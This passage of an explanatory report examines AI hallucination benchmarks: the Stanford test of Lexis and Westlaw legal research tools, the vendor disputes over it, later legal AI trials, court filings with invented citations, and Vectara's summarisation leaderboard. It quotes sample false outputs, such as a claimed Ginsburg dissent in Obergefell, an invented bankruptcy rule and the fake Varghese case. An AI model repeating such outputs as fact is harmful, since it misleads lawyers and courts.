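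The results also depend on how a model phrases its uncertainty. In one of the grader's worked examples, a model says it does not know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two people. The grader must mark this as not attempted, even though one of the names is right. A model can therefore avoid being marked wrong by saying it does not know before it guesses. This is reasonable because the reader is warned. However, SimpleQA is stricter about hedged answers, so rates on the two tests are not comparable. Ordinary users also seldom tell a model that they prefer no answer to a wrong one, and it may guess more often without that instruction.

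Some answers that count as hallucinations are hardly false. Another worked example asks which version of the software library NumPy introduced a feature. The reference answer is 1.5.0, and the grader is told to mark "1.5" as incorrect because it is incomplete. Mistakes in the reference answers have a similar effect, and they matter more as models improve. Wei and colleagues found defects in 2.8% of the SimpleQA questions they rechecked. If AA-Omniscience had the same rate, a model that answered half of the questions could be marked wrong on up to 1.4% of all questions because of the defects. Argon may answer little more than 2% of all questions incorrectly, so flaws in the test could account for a large part of its remaining error.

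All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the questions may favour related OpenAI models because GPT-5 worded them, though the results show no obvious sign of this.

Each question has a single short answer, so a model can easily decline to give it. In a long answer, the model has to decide which of dozens of details to leave out, and a model that declines to give an obscure date when asked for it might still include a wrong one in a biography. The scores also don't show what a model would do with a search tool. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with limited knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with search, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer.

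## The Stanford test of legal research tools that use retrieval

In 2023, companies that own commercial databases of cases and statutes began selling lawyers AI tools that search those databases before answering. The companies said that searching first avoided or even eliminated hallucinations. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, tested three of the tools on 202 legal queries. Two of them hallucinated on about 17% of the queries and the third on 33%.

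Those products are now old, and the rates do not describe what the companies sell today. The study is still useful because the team traced how tools with access to the real law misstated it.

### What the vendors claimed

The start-up Casetext sold an assistant called CoCounsel, built on GPT-4. JD Supra's *AI and Machine Learning Experts* describes CoCounsel as answering only from actual passages in its databases, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million in 2023. That November, it added AI-Assisted Research to Westlaw, its main legal database, and wrote that the tool avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. AI-Assisted Research also appears to have run on GPT-4, and Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) reports that the company confirmed the tool used Casetext's innovations.

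LexisNexis, the other large company in the market, had launched Lexis+ AI a month earlier. The company advertised it as providing "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Yet in May 2023, LexisNexis's Jeff Pfeifer had said that no generative AI platform was hallucination-free, according to ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform*.

Pfeifer's statement and the advertisement are compatible if "hallucination-free" means only that each link leads to a real document. Thomson Reuters sometimes used "hallucination" in a similarly narrow sense. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said in a podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the rest of his remark, in which he said that his team did not often see a made-up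 case name or statute. Another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations more broadly, as plausible responses that are completely false.

A tool can meet the narrow standard and still mislead a lawyer. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a real citation. But a different judge wrote the opinion, which was unpublished and almost never cited. The search probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff, William Luther.

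The study's definition covers misgrounded statements as well as false ones, so the answer about Judge Wilgarten counts as a hallucination even though its link works.

### 202 queries, graded by hand

The third product in the study was Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters. It searches only Practical Law, a collection of guides and checklists written by the company's lawyers, while the other two tools search cases and statutes directly. For comparison, the team tested GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval.

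The queries fall into four categories:

| Category | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors that decide whether a use of copyrighted work is fair? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private person in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case that makes it theft for a pedestrian to block sunlight from a solar panel. |
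| Factual recall | 30 | In what year did a court decide a named case? |

The second category tests the kind of question lawyers most need to research. US federal appeals courts, called circuits, can interpret the same statute differently, and a new ruling can make an old answer wrong. Eleven of the queries concern law that a circuit court had recently changed.

Forty of the 202 queries came unchanged from a bar exam course and an existing legal benchmark. The researchers wrote or adapted the rest. They preregistered the full set, depositing it with an outside body before running the test, so they could not later keep only the queries that the tools got wrong. They reworded a few queries afterwards to fix mistakes or ambiguities. Excluding those lowers Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 31% and GPT-4's from 43% to 39%.

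The team pasted each query into the legal tools by hand. For GPT-4, they added an instruction to cite cases and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would be comparable with those of the legal tools. The instruction may also have made GPT-4 guess more often, so its 43% hallucination rate could be higher than a careful user would have seen.

Three people graded the responses. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 of them and gave the same grade to 41 (85%). That is good agreement for legal work, but it means differences of a few percentage points between tools are not reliable.

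Under the study's strict grading, one false statement made the whole response incorrect, even if it had no bearing on the question, so the results are rates per response. A response that relied on an overruled case also counted as a hallucination, although Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that such a case might help a lawyer begin the research.

### Fewer hallucinations or fewer answers

A response is accurate if it is correct and cites valid support. It is incomplete if it is a refusal, misses the point of the question, or states the law correctly without a citation. The percentages below come from the study's published counts, and the last column excludes incomplete responses.

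| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | about 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | about 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of 202 queries, or 16.8%, although Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's announcement of the study, puts both rates at more than 17%. With this number of queries, the margin of error runs from roughly 12% to 23%, so chance cannot explain why the rates are above zero.

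Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had identical hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate responses. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. When it did, it was wrong almost as often as GPT-4.

By the same check, Westlaw's improvement over GPT-4 looks small. If GPT-4 had withheld responses at random until it completed as few as Westlaw did, it would have hallucinated on about 35% of the queries, compared with Westlaw's 33%. At Ask Practical Law AI's completion rate, GPT-4 would have hallucinated on about 17%, the same as that tool. Only Lexis+ AI did clearly better than GPT-4 would have at the same completion rate, hallucinating on 17% of queries compared with 38%. GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate responses than Westlaw, though that gap could be due to chance.

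These results show that comparing the hallucination rates of 33% and 43% exaggerates how much more trustworthy a completed Westlaw answer was. They do not prove that retrieval was useless in Westlaw, because the tools may have completed different sets of questions, and Westlaw's citations led to documents that a lawyer could open and check.

The hallucination rates varied by type of query:

| Category | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw | GPT-4 |
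|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 20% | 14% | 34% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or time | 19% | 26% | 41% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 5% | 23% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 3% | 13% | 17% | 57% |

Hallucination rates fell furthest below GPT-4's on factual recall queries, as one would expect when a tool can look up who wrote an opinion. But much of the drop came from incomplete responses. Westlaw gave incomplete responses to 23 of the 30 recall queries, including nine of the ten that asked only for the year of a decision, and Lexis+ AI did so for 14.

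Retrieval reduced hallucinations about recent changes in the law but did not eliminate them. GPT-4 hallucinated on nine of the 11 queries on this topic, Westlaw on six and Lexis+ AI on three.

GPT-4 did better than Lexis+ AI or Westlaw on questions with false premises. It handled both queries about Judge Wilgarten correctly, while Lexis+ AI got both wrong. One possible reason is that a search nearly always returns something, so the model has a real document to build an answer from, even when the question has no answer. The samples are too small to establish this.

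Westlaw also hallucinated on nine of 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the fair use factors, while GPT-4 did so on one and Lexis+ AI on none. A model can learn rules like these from the many textbooks and websites that explain them, so retrieval has less to add and can introduce irrelevant material.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's hallucination rate was high partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Length probably explains less than half of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words and made errors at its actual rate per word, about 31% of its complete responses would have contained a hallucination, compared with Westlaw's 44%. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers, but its complete responses contained hallucinations about as often as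 Westlaw's.

### How a tool with a real case database goes wrong

Each legal tool listed the documents its search had found. The researchers compared these with the response and could often tell whether the error came from the search or from how the model used the results. They could not see which passages the model had received, so their explanations are informed judgements. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations. The columns add up to more than 100% because some hallucinations had several causes.

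| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply or was no longer good law | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

**The search finds the wrong document.** Most search systems look for text that resembles the query, so they can confuse different legal ideas that have similar names. The team asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns people who commit a crime under a mistaken belief about the facts. The tool gave a wrong definition because it relied on a genuine source about "moral turpitude", a separate term for seriously immoral conduct.

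Sometimes a tool has to identify the underlying legal issue, as a lawyer would, before it can search well. One bar exam question asks whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI searched for material on motions to dismiss and found guidance about bankruptcy and patents.

**The document is on topic but does not apply.** A ruling may come from the wrong jurisdiction, interpret a different statute or no longer be good law. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court. Such cases can have very similar wording, and the text may contain no sign that a different rule applies.

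A tool can also pick up an overruled precedent from a case that is still valid. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI wrote that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. It linked to a later case that had described the standard, not to *Casey* itself. The later case had a positive mark from Shepard's, LexisNexis's service for checking whether a case is still good law. That mark was correct for the later case but did not cover *Casey*.

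Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations left the bad law in the answer and removed the evidence that would have warned the reader.

**Misreading the right document** was the most common cause of Westlaw's hallucinations. One query led it to a 2007 case about the online game Second Life, whose owner, Linden Research, had announced that players would keep full intellectual property rights in what they created. Westlaw's answer stated that the court itself had recognised those rights, but the passage it cited shows that the court was only describing the announcement.

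In four of the ten Westlaw hallucinations that the paper lists, the tool stated the direct opposite of the court's ruling. A judge's opinion usually sets out the losing side's arguments and the lower court's reasoning before rejecting them, so it contains many sentences that do not state the law. A model that accurately summarises one of these sentences can still misstate the ruling. Model graders could make the same mistake, which is one reason the team graded by hand.

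The model may also rely more on what it learned in training than on the documents it retrieves. Ask Practical Law AI gave the "undue burden" standard as current law and cited three articles. All three discuss the standard's reversal, and the title of one includes the words "Overturning of Roe". The researchers warn that this may happen when a model has seen far more text about an old or general rule than about the exception that applies.

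**The model accepts a false premise.** In another trial run, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court case that established a right to same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the premise and attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright, which had nothing to do with the case. Such errors were rare in the main test, where the tools usually corrected the user or reported finding no support.

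The tools also still invented some material. Westlaw quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, apparently drawing on a 1996 court decision that its search had found. But most of the paper's examples involve real sources, and Magesh and colleagues argue that this makes these errors more dangerous. A lawyer can spot a fictional case in seconds by looking it up, but finding out that the tool has misdescribed a real case requires reading it and checking whether it is still good law, which is much of the work that the tool was supposed to save.

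### The dispute over the first version

The team's first results, released on 23 May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4, but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics objected that the two legal tools were not comparable. Lexis+ AI was a general research tool that could search the whole of US law, while Ask Practical Law AI could search only practical guides.

Thomson Reuters agreed with the critics. In the company's *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who was in charge of Ask Practical Law AI, wrote that the company had not built it for research into cases and statutes and had designed it to decline questions outside its material. On this account, many of its incomplete responses were correct behaviour. This is a good reason not to treat the tool's 20% accuracy as a measure of Thomson Reuters' technology. It is a weaker excuse for the 34 hallucinations, because the tool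 answered those queries when it should have declined.

Greg Lambert, a law firm's head of knowledge services, asked the Westlaw tool the question about Justice Ginsburg, and it correctly replied that she had not dissented. LawNext also pointed out that the paper had used Dahn's "nearly zero" remark against Thomson Reuters, although he was describing the product the team had not tested.

The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and that Thomson Reuters had refused. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor on the team, said this illustrated one of the paper's main points, that the industry lacks transparency. Colbert wrote that the company provided access in the days before publication, after seeing an advance copy, but according to the paper, access came after the first release.

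LexisNexis had different complaints. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Pfeifer said that the researchers had not contacted the company, that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that a new version released in late April addressed many of the problems. He also told LawNext that the paper used a broader definition of hallucination. The company still advertised the comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which says that its product significantly outperformed the one from Thomson Reuters.

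The team ran its queries through Westlaw between 23 and 27 May and published the new results on 30 May. They were worse for Thomson Reuters than the first set. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that Westlaw's AI tool, which Thomson Reuters had called the right one for the job, hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford figure was so much lower partly because the study included types of question that customers rarely or never asked. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) found the gap between 90% and 42% too wide to dismiss and called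 for benchmarks that the whole profession could accept.

The study's counts allow a partial test of Dahn's explanation. The false-premise and factual-recall queries are the least like ordinary research, but Westlaw hallucinated on only 19% of them. Excluding them raises its hallucination rate to 37% and its accuracy to only 45%. Westlaw also gave incomplete answers to 13 of the 20 queries about how one Supreme Court case treated another. Excluding those 20 queries as well raises its accuracy to 50%, still far below 90%.

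Different grading may explain more of the gap. Under the Stanford rules, a 350-word response counts as a hallucination if one detail is wrong, and a correct answer without citations does not count as accurate. Dahn did not say what his graders counted as accurate. If they asked whether the answer was right overall, many responses could have passed his test and failed Stanford's. His reply gave no examples or breakdown of the results, so outsiders cannot check this. Magesh and colleagues released about half of their queries with the tools' responses and grades, and held back the rest to keep them a fair test for future models.

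The researchers largely agree with Thomson Reuters that the results do not estimate how often lawyers get a hallucination in everyday use. They write that this was not their aim and that they made the queries difficult on purpose. Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. The study was meant to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the marketing claimed, and 34 failures in 202 attempts are enough to show that it had not.

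### Products that have since been replaced

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in April 2025, a year after most of the tests. LexisNexis had replaced the tested version of Lexis+ AI long before then. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution because they do not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters has since built its own language model, which the company describes as competitive with Claude Opus 4.8.

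Newer models probably make fewer of the reading mistakes that caused most of Westlaw's hallucinations. A better model alone would do less for Lexis+ AI, whose most common problem was that the search missed the relevant law. The model could help by planning the search or detecting that a result did not fit, but it could not report a ruling that the search never found.

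## Later evidence on legal AI tools

No study appears to have repeated the Stanford queries on current LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products, so there is no direct measure of how much they have improved since 2024. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* lists eight other studies of AI in legal work and describes none as a repeat of the Stanford test. Outsiders could rerun the half of the queries that Magesh and colleagues released, although newer models may have been trained on them.

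The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. It comes from an experiment with law students, two benchmarks that leave out the main Westlaw and Lexis tools, and court decisions about filings with invented citations.

### A randomised trial with law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2024 experiment that it describes as the first randomised controlled trial of a retrieval tool and a reasoning model in legal work. The retrieval tool was Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, and the reasoning model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which did not search a legal database.

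The participants were 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer receives, such as a legal memo, a client email and a non-disclosure agreement. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the researchers randomly divided the students into three groups and rotated the conditions. About a third of the students therefore did each assignment under each condition, so a hard assignment could not make one tool look worse than the other.

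Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* gives the number of hallucinations found in the students' work. The last column below assumes that every student finished every assignment, for a total of 254 per condition.

| Condition | Hallucinations | Per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | about 1.6 |
| Vincent AI | 3 | about 1.2 |
| o1-preview | 11 | about 4.3 |

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertised that Vincent AI hallucinated even less than humans. A difference of one hallucination doesn't support that, and Schwarcz and colleagues themselves describe the two numbers as roughly the same. The gap between Vincent AI and o1-preview is more substantial but still uncertain. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucination, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. It would occur more often if several of the hallucinations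 came from the same student's work.

Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that retrieval reduces hallucinations. That is plausible, but Vincent AI also differed from the other tool in using a different model, GPT-4o, and in supplying its own ready-made prompts. The researchers also registered the trial in December 2024, after it had ended, and did not list hallucination counts as a planned outcome.

These numbers are far lower than the Stanford rates of 17% to 33%, but the Stanford team graded what the tools wrote, while Schwarcz and colleagues examined what students handed in after they had a chance to correct it. The trial therefore suggests that students using a retrieval tool can keep hallucinations about as rare as they are in unaided work, but it doesn't show how many errors the tool made.

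The students also worked faster with AI, and graders who did not know which tool each student had used gave them higher marks. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that overall quality rose on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, but it fell on one assignment with Vincent AI. Better writing without better accuracy could make the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

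### Vals AI's comparison with lawyers

Thomson Reuters had objected that some of the Stanford questions were unlike those its customers ask. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a report from a company that tests AI systems, is less open to that objection. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 US research questions typical of everyday practice, along with reference answers. Vals AI later dropped one question because it contained an error.

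In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resources except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymised answers.

Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, citation quality 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored between 78% and 81%, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers' accuracy was 71%, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire. The legal products did better than ChatGPT mainly on citations, where they scored 6 points higher on average.

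Graders awarded up to three points for accuracy and deducted points for omissions as well as false statements, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean a hallucination rate of 20%. LLRX nevertheless interprets the results as showing errors in about one in five answers. An average of 80% could mean that 80% of answers earned full marks and the rest earned nothing, or that 40% earned three points and 60% earned two. In the second case, every answer would have reached the right conclusion, but more than half would have contained a small mistake or gap.

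For the same reason, the lawyers' lower score does not show that they made more false statements. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI believes they lost points because their short answers left out parts of the reference answer.

As in the Stanford test, some errors came from missing the underlying legal issue. One question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized this as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products either treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right provisions, and they scored between 3% and 80%.

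Midpage and ChatGPT each had eight questions for which they reported that they could not find the right documents. ChatGPT would still answer these from what it had learned in training, and sometimes earned partial credit. The warning makes such a guess more honest, but the user still has to find a source.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing from the report. Vals AI allowed companies to withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Companies with poor results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may be better than those of the industry as a whole.

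### Harvey's benchmark and its penalty for hallucination

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, created the Legal Agent Benchmark to test AI on longer legal tasks. In one of its public examples, a model receives the contracts of a company that is about to be bought and has to write a report for the buyer's team on the change-of-control terms in those contracts.

Artificial Analysis, which also runs AA-Omniscience, tests models on 120 private tasks from Harvey, covering 24 areas of law. Three model graders check each piece of work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The score for a task is the share of graders that pass the work on every criterion, so work passed by two of the three earns two-thirds of a point.

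Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also checks the work for hallucinations against the documents supplied with the task. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the credit for the task to zero, even if the work meets every criterion. Minor hallucinations, which are errors unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, do not change the score.

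The table shows selected results from early December 2026, using each model's best listed setting.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
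| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law, the leading model, produced 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four in 120 tasks. Even if each one caused an otherwise perfect piece of work to fail, the check lowered the model's score by only about 3 percentage points, and its score without the check would have been at most about 24%.

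Most of its failures therefore came from unmet criteria. Missing one criterion is enough to lose a grader's approval. If a task had 27 criteria and the misses were independent, a model that meets 94.4% of criteria would meet all 27 only about 21% of the time.

The check probably lowered the scores of some other models much more. Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of the criteria among the 15 leading entries, but it came tenth and averaged more than one material hallucination per task. The OpenAI entries among the 15 averaged at most 0.09 per task, while those from other developers averaged between 0.36 and 1.68. One of the three graders is an OpenAI model, but Artificial Analysis found little sign that graders favoured their own developer's models.

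A rate of 0.03 is very low for work of this length, but with only 120 tasks, the share of Astra for Law's work that contains a material hallucination could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%. The graders may also have missed some errors. They checked the work only against the documents supplied, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the model would find and describe the right case in a large legal database, which is what the Stanford team tested.

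The scores do not yet show a trend. Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 14.2%, for Claude Fable 5, on the launch version of the benchmark, but that version had different tasks and did not set the score to zero for a hallucination. Vals AI runs its own version of Harvey's test, and its results are not comparable either.

### Invented citations in court filings

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. It was the first well-known case of its kind. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

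The database listed 1,455 decisions worldwide on 17 May 2026 and 1,545 on 4 June, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 1,058 of the decisions at the start of June came from the United States. By 10 October, the worldwide total was 2,184 and the US total was 1,492, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 2,334 in late November.

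People representing themselves account for most of the US entries. In October, Vaquill AI counted 885 entries from self-represented people and 587 that involved a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 already recorded for 2026.

These totals can't give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. If 1% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings contained a fake citation one year and 0.5% of 40,000 did the next, the number of bad filings would double from 100 to 200 even though the rate had halved. AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

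Courts and lawyers have also become better at catching fake citations. Charlotin has built an automated citation checker, and in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. But the database still includes only filings in which someone noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. Even the recorded cases are hard to count. In early June, when Charlotin had 1,058 US decisions, Lexis had put a warning about suspect citations on 889 and Westlaw on 797. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October by including both suspected and confirmed ones.

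The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and says hallucinations are not a major problem in the courts.

Delays in recording decisions could explain part of this decline. The November total includes 1,406 decisions dated up to the end of March, 944 of them from before 2026. On 17 May the database held only 1,455, or 49 more. Since the second quarter eventually reached 435, well over 100 decisions were probably still missing in mid-May. A similar backlog in November would be enough to account for the drop from the second quarter to the third.

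The database's growth has slowed, which is some evidence of a real decline. It gained about five decisions a day between mid-May and 10 October, and between three and four a day from then until Robert's article appeared. However, the pace also depends on how much time Charlotin spends looking for cases.

If the decline is real, it is more informative than the earlier rise, because growing use and better detection should both push the count up. A falling count would therefore suggest that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. Better models or more frequent citation checks by lawyers could be the cause. The count could also fall without any decline in briefs that cite a real case for a point it does not support, which are harder to catch.

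### Errors traced to legal products

Courts usually do not establish which AI tool produced an error. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. These figures do not show which tools are safer, because they depend on how many lawyers use each tool and which lawyers name the tools they used.

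A product that a lawyer names as a source may not have caused the errors in her filing. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, a lawyer listed Casetext and vLex among her sources. The federal appeals court fined her $2,500 but did not determine which source had produced the errors.

The link is clearer in *United States v. Farris*, which another federal appeals court decided on 3 April 2026. The lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel to prepare his work. LLRX concludes that he apparently did so after August 2025, when Thomson Reuters released a new version. The cases he cited were real, but his briefs contained false quotations and misleading arguments. He had left supervision of the AI's work to his staff. The court ruled that citing real cases did not excuse him, and warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

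Most of the Stanford team's examples were errors of this kind. *Farris* is good evidence that these errors still occur with newer products, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

The evidence on Lexis products is more limited. *Evaluating AI in Legal Operations* (Munir et al., 2025) compared Lexis+ AI with ChatGPT-4, Copilot, DeepSeek and Llama 3. Lexis+ AI performed best, but all five tools hallucinated. LLRX dates the tests to 2024, before LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant.

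Fake cases can also get into the databases that retrieval tools search. The judge in *Mata* attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as a warning. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both imported the fake case's full text and added links to the citations in it, some of which led to other fake cases. Both services fixed this within days, but they have since occasionally linked a fake citation to a real case with the same reference number. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a warning system meant to prevent such links.

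An AI tool could repeat a fake case that it found quoted in a real court decision, much as Lexis+ AI once repeated an overruled abortion standard. *Varghese*, at least, has done little damage in the courts. By June 2026, only one other court had cited it, in a decision disciplining a lawyer over hallucinated cases.

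## Errors in summarising a document the model has been given

When a legal research tool gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the right case or the model may have misread it. Researchers can rule out a failed search by putting the right text in the prompt and asking the model only to summarise it. Vectara, which sells retrieval systems to businesses, runs a well-known test of this kind. On short articles, the best models had hallucination rates below 1% in August 2025. When Vectara switched to longer and harder documents a few months later, several leading models had rates above 10%.

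### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* describes the original test, in which the company gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and asked for a concise summary based only on the text. The median article had about 217 words, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Vectara and the University of Waterloo.

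HHEM, a classifier trained only to detect hallucinations, then compares each summary with its source and scores it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. Groundedness is judged for the summary as a whole, so one unsupported word can be enough to fail it. Articles that a model declines to summarise do not count towards its rate.

Vectara argues that the test predicts how a model will behave in a RAG system, where it largely summarises search results. In August 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 0.8% and GPT-5 1.4%, the last two at high reasoning settings. Vectara calculated these rates on the 831 documents that every model had summarised, so 0.7% is about six summaries, and Gemini's underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.6%. The test had also stopped tracking general ability. Claude Opus 4.1 had a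 rate of 4.2%, higher than the 1.9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and far less capable model.

### Longer and harder documents

In November 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with about 7,700 new ones, which it keeps private. They are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as complex, including a passage from a technical manual on how the settings of 16 pins control a processor's startup.

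| Model | Short articles, August 2025 | New documents, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning setting | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the new test, beating much stronger models. GPT-5's rate at least doubled from the earlier test, and rose at least sevenfold if Vectara used the high reasoning setting both times. GPT-5's rate near 1% on short news articles was therefore a poor guide to how often it would make unsupported statements about a manual or a long contract.

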